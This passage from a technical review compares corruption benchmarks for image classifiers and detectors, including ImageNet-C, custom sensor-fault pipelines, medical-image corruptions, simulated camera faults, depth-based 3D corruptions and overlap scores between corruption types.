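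There is some evidence that familiar corruptions can help predict failures on rephotographed images. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ordinary synthetic corruptions to predict which photographs a model would get wrong after they were shown on a screen or printed, then photographed again. For each of 44 classifiers, they ranked the images it labelled correctly when clean by the probability it gave the right label under corruption. Under mild conditions, the fifth with the lowest probabilities contained 67% of the screen failures and 45% of the print failures. The fifth on which the model was least confident when clean contained 58% and 36%.

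The advantage over clean confidence is only nine points in each case, and the study predicts which images will fail, not which model will do best. Still, it shows that a corruption can be useful in practice even if the model has already seen it. A team preparing for known camera faults gets more from corruptions that resemble those faults, even if they were common in the model's training data. LAION-C suits a team that doesn't know what its model will encounter, or wants to check whether a good ImageNet-C score reflects more than familiarity with the corruptions.

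## The case for a pipeline built for one use

A team that knows which camera it will use, and where, has less need to test for unexpected faults. Supporters of custom pipelines hold that a system should be tested on the faults that its own camera, weather and data link produce, about as often and as strongly as they occur in service. An indoor factory camera is never exposed to snow, frost or fog, yet these make up a fifth of an ImageNet-C score. The score leaves out lost scan lines and dirty lens covers, even if they cause most of the factory's bad frames.

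Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights corruptions by how common they are, which supports building a pipeline for one use. No single set of weights would suit every user, but a team with one product can, in principle, measure how often each corruption occurs in its own images.

*SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a framework for testing systems that build a map from a moving camera's images, turns this view into three requirements. Settings should be in physical units where possible, such as metres of visibility in fog or millimetres of rain per hour, so that an engineer can compare a failure point with weather records. Effects that vary with distance in the real world should also do so in the test. Testers should be able to combine faults, because rain on a dirty lens can do more harm than either problem alone. ImageNet-C meets none of these requirements, since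 it uses numbered severity levels, adds fog that doesn't vary with distance, and applies only one corruption at a time.

### Sensor faults in concept bottleneck models

Zhang and colleagues' pipeline is a good detailed example because they publish the settings and results for every fault. They built it for concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that score an image on readable concepts (for a bird, such as a yellow crest or a hooked bill) and calculate the label from those scores alone. Corruption can therefore give the user a wrong label, wrong reasons, or both.

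The three tested models share a CLIP encoder but differ in what comes after it. DCBM gets its concepts by grouping similar crops from training photographs. Label-free CBM starts from concept names. Post-hoc CBM does the same on ImageNet, but for the bird photographs it uses 112 attributes that people had labelled.

The four corruptions that Zhang and colleagues took from ImageNet-C are one from each family: Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression. Their own six faults have these settings:

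| Custom fault | What it imitates | Setting | Severity 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel dropout | Scattered dead pixels | Chance of losing each pixel | 1, 3, 7, 13, 22% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Bit errors | Chance of changing each pixel | 1, 3, 7, 13, 22% |
| Sparse occlusion | Dust or droplets | Area covered | 2, 5, 10, 18, 30% |
| Patch masking | One large object in the way | Area covered | 2, 5, 10, 18, 30% |
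| Row and column dropout | Lost scan lines | Share of lines lost | 2, 5, 10, 17, 25% |
| Structured dropout | A regular grid of lost pixels | Share of pixels lost | 1/64, 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 |

There was no published scale for these faults, so the team set the levels with two image-similarity metrics. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, measures how much the pixel values change on average:

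$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Here pixel values run from 0 to 1, and MSE is the average squared difference between the clean and degraded values. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. At 25 decibels the typical change is about 6% of the full brightness range, and at 12 decibels it is about 25%. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows and equals 1 for identical images.

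The team measured both on 500 images per dataset before evaluating any model. They aimed for a PSNR near 25 and a high SSIM at severity 1, and for a PSNR of about 12 to 14 and an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40 at severity 5. Choosing strengths this way makes it harder to favour a particular model. (Nobody could confirm their other aim, above-chance accuracy at severity 5, without running one.)

Only random pixel dropout and row and column dropout meet both targets at severity 5 on ImageNet. Structured dropout narrowly misses the SSIM target, and the other two faults miss it by more. Patch masking has an SSIM of 0.67 because it leaves 70% of the picture intact, while salt-and-pepper noise has an SSIM of 0.14 because it disturbs nearly every small window. Each fault has only one setting, so there may be no value that meets both targets.

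### What the custom faults revealed

These are DCBM's results at severity 5. The similarity figures are for ImageNet. DCBM's clean accuracy is 70% on ImageNet and 76% on the bird photographs.

| Corruption | Source | PSNR | SSIM | ImageNet accuracy, % | Bird accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | ImageNet-C | 13.4 | 0.17 | 5 | 3 |
| Motion blur | ImageNet-C | 18.0 | 0.47 | 14 | 9 |
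| Salt-and-pepper noise | Custom | 11.4 | 0.14 | 18 | 17 |
| Random pixel dropout | Custom | 12.8 | 0.30 | 23 | 14 |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet-C | 24.7 | 0.71 | 24 | 14 |
| Fog | ImageNet-C | 12.2 | 0.47 | 28 | 28 |
| Row and column dropout | Custom | 12.3 | 0.36 | 35 | 21 |
| Sparse occlusion | Custom | 12.3 | 0.61 | 38 | 17 |
| Structured dropout | Custom | 12.2 | 0.28 | 38 | 26 |
| Patch masking | Custom | 11.8 | 0.67 | 47 | 16 |

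The harshest corruption on ImageNet came from the old benchmark, so a team that only wanted to find the worst case could have skipped the custom work. The mildest corruption was a custom one, although patch masking changed the pixels more than Gaussian noise did, as measured by PSNR. DCBM's accuracy averaged 33% under the six custom corruptions and 18% under the four older ones.

The calibration also didn't make the faults equally difficult. JPEG compression changed the pixels far less than patch masking did, yet DCBM was only half as accurate under JPEG compression. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that equal severity doesn't mean equal difficulty across corruption types. They describe their custom faults at severity 5 as often harsher than the older ones, which is true of how much they change the pixels but not of how much they reduce accuracy on ImageNet.

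The custom faults are easier to justify on the bird photographs. Covering 2% of each picture with small specks lowered DCBM's accuracy from 76% to 47%, but Post-hoc CBM's only from 78% to 69%. Both models receive the same CLIP output, so the difference must arise after the encoder. At severity 5, the gap between them is 25 points under sparse occlusion and at most 14 under the four ImageNet-C corruptions. Someone choosing a model for a wildlife camera with a dusty lens would underestimate this gap if they tested only with the ImageNet-C corruptions.

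Results also changed with image size. On CIFAR-10's small images, structured dropout was the most damaging fault for all three models, with accuracy of 22–25%, compared with 40–44% under Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, it was among the least damaging. The comparison with noise is not quite fair because CIFAR-10-C uses much weaker noise than ImageNet-C. But structured dropout also did far more damage on CIFAR-10 than the other custom faults, most of which changed the pixels by a similar amount.

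Some of the pipeline's findings came from how it scored the model rather than from the faults it introduced. When 2% of an ImageNet image is masked, Label-free CBM's accuracy falls only from 75.5% to 72%, but its highest-scoring concept changes in 48% of images. Some of those changes may be between near-synonyms, since the model has 4,589 concepts. Still, a user who relies on that concept as the reason for a prediction would want to know about the changes, which accuracy alone doesn't measure.

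The team also used the results to improve the models. They ranked concepts by how much their scores changed under corruption, removed the least stable ones and retrained the final layer. At severity 3, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on the birds. Removing the same number of concepts at random never helped. The ranking depended more on the variety of corruptions than on any particular one. Leaving any one out barely changed it, but a ranking based on a single corruption had a correlation of only 0.65 to 0.71 with the full ranking.

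The pipeline only partly meets this view's own standard, though. Its kinds of sensor fault are plausible, but their strengths were chosen to meet similarity targets rather than based on broken cameras. Probably nobody would keep using a camera with 22% of its pixels dead. Zhang and colleagues list behaviour under real sensor degradation as untested.

### Corruptions for medical images

Medicine is perhaps the clearest case for a separate list, because fog and snow make no sense on an X-ray. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, went through the literature on imaging faults and chose corruptions for each of 12 datasets, which cover nine kinds of medical image. All 12 get JPEG compression and pixelation. The rest depends on the equipment:

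| Images | Some of the chosen corruptions |
|---|---|
| Tissue slides and blood cells | Stain deposits, air bubbles, defocus |
| Chest X-rays and abdominal CT scans | Several kinds of noise, changed gamma (the brightness curve) |
| Skin lesions | Black corners from the magnifying instrument, characters overlaid by the camera |
| Breast ultrasound | Speckle noise from scattered sound waves, low contrast |

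Di Salvo and colleagues also changed the scoring to use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class. If 90% of the patients in a dataset are healthy, a model that always answers "healthy" is useless but has 90% accuracy. Its balanced accuracy is 50%. They subtract balanced accuracy from one to get an error, then divide by AlexNet's error as ImageNet-C does, so a score above 100 is worse than AlexNet's.

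| Network | Clean balanced accuracy, % | Corrupted balanced accuracy, % | Error score, JPEG and pixelation | Error score, task-specific faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 177 | 95 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 145 | 78 |
| VGG-16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 128 | 80 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 74 | 71 |

Averaged over all corruptions, ResNet-50 scores 131.5, the worst of the five networks. On ImageNet-C it scores 76.7, much better than AlexNet. A hospital that picked a network by its ImageNet-C score could therefore have chosen badly, which is a reason to test networks on the kind of images they will be used on.

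The change in ranking is much weaker support for writing new corruptions. ResNet-50 is slightly better than AlexNet on the task-specific faults, such as bubbles and black corners, and falls furthest behind on JPEG compression and pixelation, which are both already in ImageNet-C. So the ranking probably changed because of the images and the training. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that the size of the training sets played a part, and the smallest has only 546 images.

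They also used their corruptions as training augmentation and measured the effect by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a negative one. Training on the medical corruptions raised a ResNet-18's average AUC on the corrupted tests by 9.2 points, compared with 3.9 for RandAugment, a general-purpose augmentation method. The gain was 4.0 points when they left the tested family of corruptions out of training. Nearly all of the advantage over RandAugment therefore came from training on the kind of corruption in the test, much as Mintun and colleagues would predict.

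Experts in the same field can also choose quite different corruptions. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces MediMeta-C, which has seven general corruptions, including Gaussian noise, motion blur and zoom blur. The paper criticises MedMNIST-C for its low-resolution images and for using corruptions specific to one type of scan. Di Salvo and colleagues consider those scan-specific corruptions the main strength of MedMNIST-C. Neither team resolves the disagreement by counting how often each fault occurs in clinics.

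### Broken cameras and simulated ones

For object detectors, *real word corruptions* (the typo is in the title) groups 16 faults by the part of the camera system that fails. It assigns five to the camera itself, including a damaged focus motor, an obstructed lens and even fog. Eight are in the image signal processor, which turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture, and include faulty white balance and failed correction of bad pixels. The other three are further along, in timing, memory or cabling.

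A list like this helps engineers because each fault can be traced to a part that someone can inspect or replace. Becker and colleagues, who classify faults by cause and appearance, tested object detectors on all 16 faults and on ImageNet-C's corruptions. They found that the camera and system faults caused abrupt failures that the standard corruptions represent poorly. This is better evidence for custom faults than the medical results, because both tests used the same images and detectors.

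The severity levels still look arbitrary. Becker and colleagues measured a drop in PSNR from 17.8 at level 1 to 7.1 at level 5 for memory faults, which comes close to destroying the image, but only from 29.9 to 27.3 for faulty white balance. Unless real white-balance faults are that mild, a detector that handles level 5 has shown little robustness to them.

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), an open-source package from the software company Kitware, simulates the process of taking a picture. According to NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, users can vary the focal length, the lens opening, the spacing of the sensor's pixels and how efficiently the sensor turns light into an electrical signal. Some of these simulations use pyBSM, a library that models how light travels through the air and how a sensor records it. A team can use them to estimate whether its model would still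 work with a cheaper sensor before buying one.

RichardWebster and Veenhuis, in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, show the procedure for a detector on a drone. They use the detector's 23 detections of people and vehicles in an aerial photograph as the reference. Then they add haze in 30 steps and measure how well the new detections match the old ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 (a perfect match). The score falls almost linearly to zero at a haze factor of about 2.5. Small and distant objects disappear at around 1.0, and the sample report recommends countermeasures or extra training for haze factors above 1.5.

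Droplets on the lens give a less regular curve, because their position matters as well as their number. RichardWebster and Veenhuis recommend repeating the test with different random placements, and suggest that a boat operator might also clean the lens. Testing a whole system is useful because the simplest fix may not involve changing the model.

The demonstration uses one photograph, for simplicity, so its thresholds don't apply to any real drone. Its haze factor of 1.5 is also not a visibility in metres, so a pilot couldn't look it up in a forecast. The notebook also seems to contain a mistake. Its explanation of the result relies partly on a depth map that makes haze thicker near the horizon, but the test code never supplies one, and without it the program treats the scene as flat. Many teams have run ImageNet-C and could notice such a mistake, but a private pipeline may only ever have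 one set of users.

### Requirements and pass marks

The builders described so far chose their faults from experience, the literature or a parts list. Safety engineers prefer to start from a written requirement, which determines what to test and what counts as passing. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) specify both for image recognition in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*.

They chose transformations with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision, from the light source to the camera. They kept 954 of its 1,470 entries, dropping those that a change to a single image can't represent. They then gathered 50 transformations from ImageNet-C and the software library Albumentations, 45 of which matched a hazard on the list. Of these, 31 could vary smoothly in strength. Keeping one transformation per hazard entry left eight: contrast, brightness, defocus blur,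 frost, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise and two kinds of colour change.

This makes the choice traceable, because anyone who objects to frost can look up the hazard it represents. But the method starts from transformations that already exist in software, so the test leaves out any hazard that nobody has programmed.

For the pass mark, Hu and colleagues measure how much a transformation changes the picture for a human viewer:

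$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if people can't see the change, or it improves the image}\\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the transformed one. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, with 1 meaning all of it. This scale is used instead of the program's own settings because the same setting can have opposite effects on different images. Extra brightness, for example, makes a dark photograph easier to read and a bright one harder.

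About 2,000 people then took part in experiments on recognising cars in transformed photographs. From their answers, the team estimated the largest visual change that leaves human performance unaffected, and called it the threshold $t$. The first requirement is that, within that range, the model's accuracy should not drop either:

$$\mathrm{accuracy}\big(\text{images with }\Delta_v\le t\big)\ \ge\ \mathrm{accuracy}\big(\text{original images}\big)$$

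For frost, $t$ is 0.84. A separate consistency requirement is that the model should keep giving the answers it gave for the originals, right or wrong. Its threshold for frost is 0.91. This requirement needs no correct labels because it compares the model's answers with each other. The researchers checked 13 trained classifiers this way and report finding reliability gaps that existing methods missed.

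A human threshold is easier to defend than an arbitrary severity level, particularly for a job like driving that people already do. But the accuracy requirement can favour the worse model. Suppose one model drops from 95% to 93% in frost, while another stays at 60%. The first fails and the second passes, although the first is far more accurate in frost. A team would also need to set a minimum accuracy. The threshold comes from people recognising cars, so another task needs new human data. It also doesn't measure how often a windscreen frosts over.

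NRTK's documentation instead bases the pass mark on the consequences of a mistake. A 2% loss of detection accuracy might not matter for counting vehicles but could matter a great deal for identifying threats. It advises teams to set the acceptable loss before running any tests. Teams that see the results first may be tempted to accept whatever the model achieved.

### The builder's guesses and the field data that could replace them

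All of these pipelines can be criticized for relying on the builder's guesses about deployment instead of evidence. The builder decides which faults to include, how strong to make them and how to imitate them. Any fault the builder forgot has no effect on the score, yet the team may trust that score more than one from ImageNet-C because the test resembles their own product. *COCO-O* (2023), a benchmark of natural shifts for object detectors, similarly notes that it remains unclear whether synthetic corruptions in general approximate real conditions.

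More detailed physics doesn't remove the doubt, because a simulation can model a lens correctly and still leave out the salt that dries on it. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* describes checks of the mathematics, comparisons with real degraded images where these exist, and feedback from test engineers, but lists real-world benchmarking and independent validation as in progress.

A team could answer the objection with field data, but it would need several kinds. The most basic are the frequency and strength of each fault, taken from maintenance records or a random sample of stored frames. Rare faults are hard to measure this way. If a team checks 3,000 independent frames and finds no lost scan lines, it can be about 95% confident that they affect fewer than one frame in 1,000. For a camera recording 30 frames a second, that could still mean nearly two affected frames a minute. Neighbouring frames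 aren't independent, so the 3,000 have to come from many hours and places.

The team also needs labelled images with the real fault, to check that the synthetic version lowers accuracy by a similar amount and makes the model fail on similar pictures. Ideally, each real image would be paired with a clean image of the same scene. *Failure or Drift?* points out that real recordings of bad weather usually also differ from clear-weather recordings in route and sensor, so a drop in performance may not be due to the weather. Driving the same route with the same camera on a clear day and a foggy one would remove most of that problem, though the team may have to wait for fog.

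A team with all this data should test for common faults on the real images, but a synthetic pipeline is still useful for rare faults, for combinations the team hasn't recorded yet, and for hardware it hasn't bought. It can also help the team decide what to record. NRTK's documentation recommends using synthetic tests to find the conditions that hurt a model most, collecting real images of those first, and describing the synthetic results as "indicative of potential sensitivity" until then. If a team can label only 1,000 field images, it will probably learn more by concentrating on the two or three faults its pipeline flagged than by spreading the labels evenly over everything that could go wrong. It should still reserve some labels for a random sample of ordinary frames, because only those can reveal a fault nobody thought to simulate.

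## How custom transformations compare in kind with existing ones

A team that writes its own corruptions may be repeating existing work. One of Zhang and colleagues' six custom faults, salt-and-pepper noise, is similar to ImageNet-C's impulse noise, although they describe all six as faults that ImageNet-C doesn't cover. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe impulse noise as a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, and both imitate bit errors. The main difference is that Zhang and colleagues change all three colour channels together, so their specks are black or white instead of coloured.

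Many custom pipelines include some transformations that repeat existing ones under a new name and a few that test something the standard set leaves out. Researchers can catch obvious repeats by reading the descriptions, but they have to test models on both corruptions to find out whether robustness to one brings robustness to the other.

### Sorting corruptions by cause and by visible effect

Becker and colleagues give every corruption two labels. One is its cause, meaning the stage at which the fault mainly arises:

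- **Environment:** fog, snow, or dirt in front of the lens.
- **Sensor and optics:** electronic noise or a lens out of focus.
- **Image processing:** wrong white balance, lossy compression, and other faults in the software that produces the finished picture.
- **Transmission and system:** faults in memory, cabling or timing.

The other label is one of eleven visible effects, including noise, blur, occlusion (something covering part of the picture) and geometric distortion.

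The single label "blur" isn't enough, because it covers effects with different causes. A lens blurs objects outside its range of focus, by an amount that depends on the aperture and each object's distance. Motion blur smears the picture in one direction, by an amount that depends on the shutter speed and how fast the camera or the object moves. Image-processing software can also smooth a picture too much, usually by the same amount everywhere. A detector that copes with a program's "Gaussian blur" may still fail on the other kinds. The remedies also differ, since a faster shutter doesn't correct a badly focused lens.

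Becker and colleagues then sort corruptions into twelve groups. Four causes and eleven effects could give 44 combinations, but the groups mostly follow the effect, and most groups have one usual cause. All the blurs are therefore in one group, distinguished only by their cause labels. Some placements are debatable, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. Their definition of the brightness group mentions gamma, the brightness curve, yet they assign a gamma-correction fault to the contrast and texture group.

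### Crowded and empty categories

The table below shows how many transformations from each of six test sets fall into each group. Two of the sets have not been discussed yet. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) introduced 20 corruptions, most of which account for the shape of the scene. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) brings together 49 transformations for testing vision-language models. The ImageNet-C column follows Becker and colleagues' own assignments, and the other columns apply their definitions as closely as possible.

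| Visible effect | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | 3D Common Corruptions | LAION-C | VLM-RobustBench | Zhang and colleagues' six faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3 | 6 | 2 | – | 4 | 2 |
| Blur | 4 | – | 4 | – | 5 | – |
| Weather | 3 | – | 1 | – | 5 | – |
| Compression and quantisation | 1 | – | 3 | – | 2 | – |
| Colour | – | – | – | – | 8 | – |
| Brightness and lighting | 1 | – | 3 | 1 | 4 | – |
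| Geometry and viewpoint | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 | – |
| Resolution and resampling | 1 | – | – | – | 3 | – |
| Occlusion | – | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Contrast, sharpness and texture | 1 | – | – | 2 | 5 | – |
| Transmission and readout | – | – | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| Changes over time | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 20 | 6 | 49 | 6 |

Noise and blur make up 30 of the 106 transformations and nearly half of ImageNet-C. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) had already objected that ImageNet-C has three noises and four blurs but no occlusion, translation or rotation.

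Later sets have filled much of that gap. Twelve of the 15 geometric changes come from 3D Common Corruptions and VLM-RobustBench. Geometric changes are awkward to test in object detection because the bounding boxes should move with the image. Becker and colleagues applied elastic distortion without moving the boxes, so part of the measured drop in performance comes from labels that no longer fit.

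Resampling appears only four times, although any program that resizes an image can introduce it. Transmission and readout faults are rarer still, limited to video stream errors in 3D Common Corruptions and to the lost scan lines and regular grid of lost pixels in Zhang and colleagues' pipeline. All six sets present single images, so none tests faults that involve change over time. Becker and colleagues list twelve of these, including flicker, dropped frames and a lens that repeatedly refocuses.

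None of the six sets combines corruptions, and one likely reason is the number of possible combinations. Fifteen corruptions at five levels make 75 tests, but applying two different ones in sequence makes 15 × 14 × 25, or 5,250. The order matters because blurring a noisy picture smooths away much of the noise, whereas noise added after blurring stays sharp. Becker and colleagues' software can apply such sequences, and they ask anyone who uses them to report the order.

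### Blur and fog that follow the scene

A transformation can also be new because it imitates a familiar fault more accurately. Like its fog, ImageNet-C's defocus blur ignores distance. Most of Kar and colleagues' corruptions use a depth map, which records the distance from the camera to each point in the picture. They make fog with a standard optical model:

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

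Here $R(x)$ is the clean colour at pixel $x$, $I(x)$ is the foggy one, and $A$ is the colour of the light that the fog scatters towards the camera. $t(x)$ is the share of the object's own light that gets through, which falls as the distance $d(x)$ and the fog's thickness $\beta$ increase. If $\beta$ is 0.05 per metre, a car 10 metres away keeps 61% of its contrast and one 50 metres away keeps 8%. Under ImageNet-C's formula, both cars would keep the same share.

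To imitate a camera's focus, the program divides the picture into layers by distance, keeps one layer sharp and blurs the others according to how far they are from it. For motion blur, it turns the picture into a cloud of 3D points, moves a virtual camera along a short path and blends the resulting views. Nearby objects shift more between views, so they blur more. A few corruptions, such as moving the camera until a plant hides part of a fridge, need a complete 3D model.

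ImageNet has no depth maps, but a neural network can estimate them. Kar and colleagues tested indoor scenes with known depth and found a correlation of 0.79 between a model's errors on corruptions made with estimated depth and its errors on those made with true depth. A team can therefore apply the depth-based corruptions to ordinary photographs, though less accurately than with true depth.

Kar and colleagues then tested whether their 3D corruptions overlap with ImageNet-C's 2D ones. They took a model that predicts which way each surface in an image faces and measured how strongly its errors under different corruptions correlate. The average correlation was 0.32 between pairs of 2D corruptions, 0.28 between pairs of 3D ones and 0.30 between a 2D one and a 3D one. They conclude that the two sets overlap little. But if the 3D corruptions were a separate kind, the mixed pairs should have a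 clearly lower correlation than the other pairs. Their average falls between the other two, so a 3D corruption differs from the 2D ones about as much as the 2D ones differ from one another.

Their training results give a clearer picture. These are the errors of one type of network, where lower is better:

| Corruptions used in extra training | Flat corruptions | 3D corruptions | Pictures refocused in After Effects | Ordinary photographs (angular error) |
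|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 | 24.42 |
| Flat | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 | 23.67 |
| Flat and 3D | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 | 24.65 |

Training on flat corruptions reduced the error by 10% on flat corruptions but by only 3% on 3D ones. Adding 3D corruptions reduced it by a further 8% and 9%, respectively. *Omnidata* (2021) similarly reports that models trained with 3D refocusing alone handled both flat blur and 3D refocusing better than models trained with flat blur. A team that wants its tests or training to cover both kinds of corruption has some reason to prefer the 3D version.

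The benefit for real cameras is less certain. Errors on Kar and colleagues' refocused images correlate strongly (0.80) with errors on versions made in Adobe After Effects, a professional editing program, but those versions are also synthetic, although more carefully made. On ordinary photographs, adding 3D training slightly increased the error, from 23.67 to 24.65. Kar and colleagues warn that this measure sometimes varies a lot because the photographs have few labelled points.

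"3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation" also introduces a 3D version of ImageNet-C for classifiers. Overall trends resemble those on the original, with some useful exceptions. For example, ANT, which trains networks on difficult noise, beats AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two do about equally well on the 3D version. This result would help a team choosing between the two methods for conditions other than noise.

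### ImageNet-C, image-quality distortions and camera faults

Becker and colleagues compared three families of corruptions on object detection. They applied 59 corruptions at five levels each to 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes and ran the detector YOLOv10 on the corrupted images. They used three other detectors as a check.

The 19 corruptions from ImageNet-C (its 15 plus four extras) generally lowered detection scores more than the 24 distortions from image-quality research did at the same numbered level. This is to be expected, because image-quality researchers choose distortions to study how people judge pictures, and a picture can look noticeably worse while its objects remain easy to recognise.

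The remaining 16 imitated camera and system faults, whose abrupt failures neither of the other families represented well. (Becker and colleagues classify 17, but the test omits failed synchronisation, which probably wouldn't show in a single frame.)

The comparison has weaknesses. Becker and colleagues describe the differences between families in words and chart individual corruptions, but don't give an average for each family. Five of the 24 image-quality distortions, including impulse noise and colour shift, also seem to have malfunctioned. By the paper's measurements, they left the pictures effectively unchanged at every level, which would make the family look milder than it is.

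The evidence on camera faults is more convincing because it covers how detectors fail as well as how badly. Still, an abrupt failure may only mean that the fault gets much stronger from one severity level to the next. Four detectors are also too few to establish whether models would rank differently under camera faults than on ImageNet-C.

### The overlap score

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) compares two corruptions more directly, by measuring how much training on one makes a network robust to the other. If training on blur makes a network robust to pixelation and vice versa, a benchmark that includes both partly counts the same ability twice.

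They define a network's robustness to a corruption as its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its clean accuracy. To compare corruptions $A$ and $B$, they train three copies of the same network: one on clean images only, one with $A$ added to the training images, and one with $B$ added. The simplest measure of overlap would add up how much training on $A$ helps against $B$ and how much training on $B$ helps against $A$. But some corruptions leave more room for improvement than others, so they divide each gain by the gain from training on the tested corruption itself:

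$$O_{A,B}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_B^{A}-R_B^{0}}{R_B^{B}-R_B^{0}}+\frac{R_A^{B}-R_A^{0}}{R_A^{A}-R_A^{0}}\right)\right\}$$

The subscript of each $R$ is the corruption used in testing, and the superscript is the corruption used in training, with 0 for training on clean images. The score is 1 when $A$ and $B$ are the same corruption, and 0 when training on either doesn't help with the other.

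Suppose a network trained on clean images keeps 50% of its accuracy under pixelation. Training on pixelation raises that to 90%, and training on blur raises it to 70%. Blur training therefore provides 20 of the 40 points gained by pixelation training, a ratio of 0.5. Under blur, the clean-trained network keeps 40% of its accuracy, the blur-trained network 90%, and the pixelation-trained network 55%. Pixelation training therefore provides 15 of the 50 points gained by blur training, a ratio of 0.3. The overlap score is the average of the two ratios, 0.4.

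The 2019 experiments by Laugros and colleagues predate the overlap score, but their results are enough to calculate it. A network trained on clean images kept 61% of its accuracy under defocus blur and 74% under motion blur. Training on defocus blur raised these figures to 98% and 94%, and training on motion blur instead raised them to 90% and 99%. The two blurs therefore have an overlap score of about 0.79, compared with about 0.93 for Gaussian and speckle noise.

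Those results seem to contradict Geirhos and colleagues, whose networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise did almost no better than chance on uniform noise. The strength of the noise may explain much of the difference. The 2019 experiments used noise mild enough for an untreated network to keep about 80% of its accuracy, and harsher noises might overlap less. An overlap score therefore applies to two corruptions at particular strengths, and a team that changes the strengths should calculate it again.

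### What ImageNet-C counts several times

Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 of ImageNet's classes. Two different network designs gave very similar results. The noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped substantially, probably because they all damage fine texture. ImageNet-C therefore gives extra weight to one kind of robustness.

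They also looked for corruptions with no overlap at all. Of the extra ones they tried, two had a score of zero with everything in ImageNet-C. "Border" paints a plain frame 10 to 45 pixels thick around the picture, which is 224 pixels wide. "Obstruction" covers part of it with a plain square 50 to 120 pixels wide, or about 5 to 29% of the area. They then tested ResNet-50 networks trained with methods that do well on ImageNet-C. The scores below are corruption errors, where 100 is AlexNet's level and lower is better:

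| Training method | Noises, blurs and pixelation | ImageNet-C's other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods helped more with the eight overlapping corruptions than with the other seven. Three of them did worse than ordinary training on both border and obstruction. DeepAugment improved the score on the overlapping corruptions by 22 points but worsened the score on obstruction by nine.

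This is strong evidence that a simple custom transformation can test something ImageNet-C doesn't. It also supports part of Zhang and colleagues' claim, because their patch masking is much like obstruction and so probably measures something ImageNet-C doesn't. But patch masking is new only compared with ImageNet-C, since VLM-RobustBench includes borders and three kinds of mask.

A corruption's appearance is a less reliable guide to its family than these tests. ImageNet-C's frosted-glass blur is named as a blur, but Mintun and colleagues found that it often behaves more like noise, probably because it shuffles pixels at random. It seems to overlap with both families, since training on it in the 2019 experiments also helped against defocus blur, raising retained accuracy from 61% to 96%.

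Measuring distance in a network's internal features can mislead too. Mintun and colleagues included "blue noise sample" in ImageNet-C-bar because it appeared far from everything in ImageNet-C by this measure. They admit that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise and that the large distance may be a failure of their measure. All seven augmentation methods they tested reduced the error on it, by 8 to 34 percentage points, which suggests that it is not a completely new problem.

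### Forty candidates in six categories

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, extended the method to 40 candidate corruptions. They listed each one's overlap scores with all the candidates, then used a clustering algorithm to group corruptions with similar lists. They increased the number of groups until the average correlation between lists in the same group passed 0.5, which took six groups.

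Five of the six categories are easy to name: spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts (which include noise) and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixed group whose members overlap much less. Laugros and colleagues expect that adding more candidates would split it up.

These categories came from training one small network repeatedly, so they might not apply to other models. To check, Laugros and colleagues measured how much accuracy 21 existing models lost under each corruption. The average correlation between losses was 0.67 for two corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for two in different categories. A model's loss under one blur therefore predicts its loss under another fairly well, but tells us very little about its loss under a colour change.

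### Whether a balanced set predicts natural shifts better

Laugros and colleagues then used the categories to build thousands of small benchmarks at random. For each, they correlated the 21 models' accuracy losses on the synthetic images with their losses on natural test sets. Benchmarks that covered more categories had higher correlations, even with the same number of corruptions. The average was 0.67 for six corruptions from two categories and 0.72 for six from six categories. Among benchmarks of 12 corruptions, the average fell from 0.74 when the corruptions were evenly divided among categories to 0.68 when the division was most uneven.

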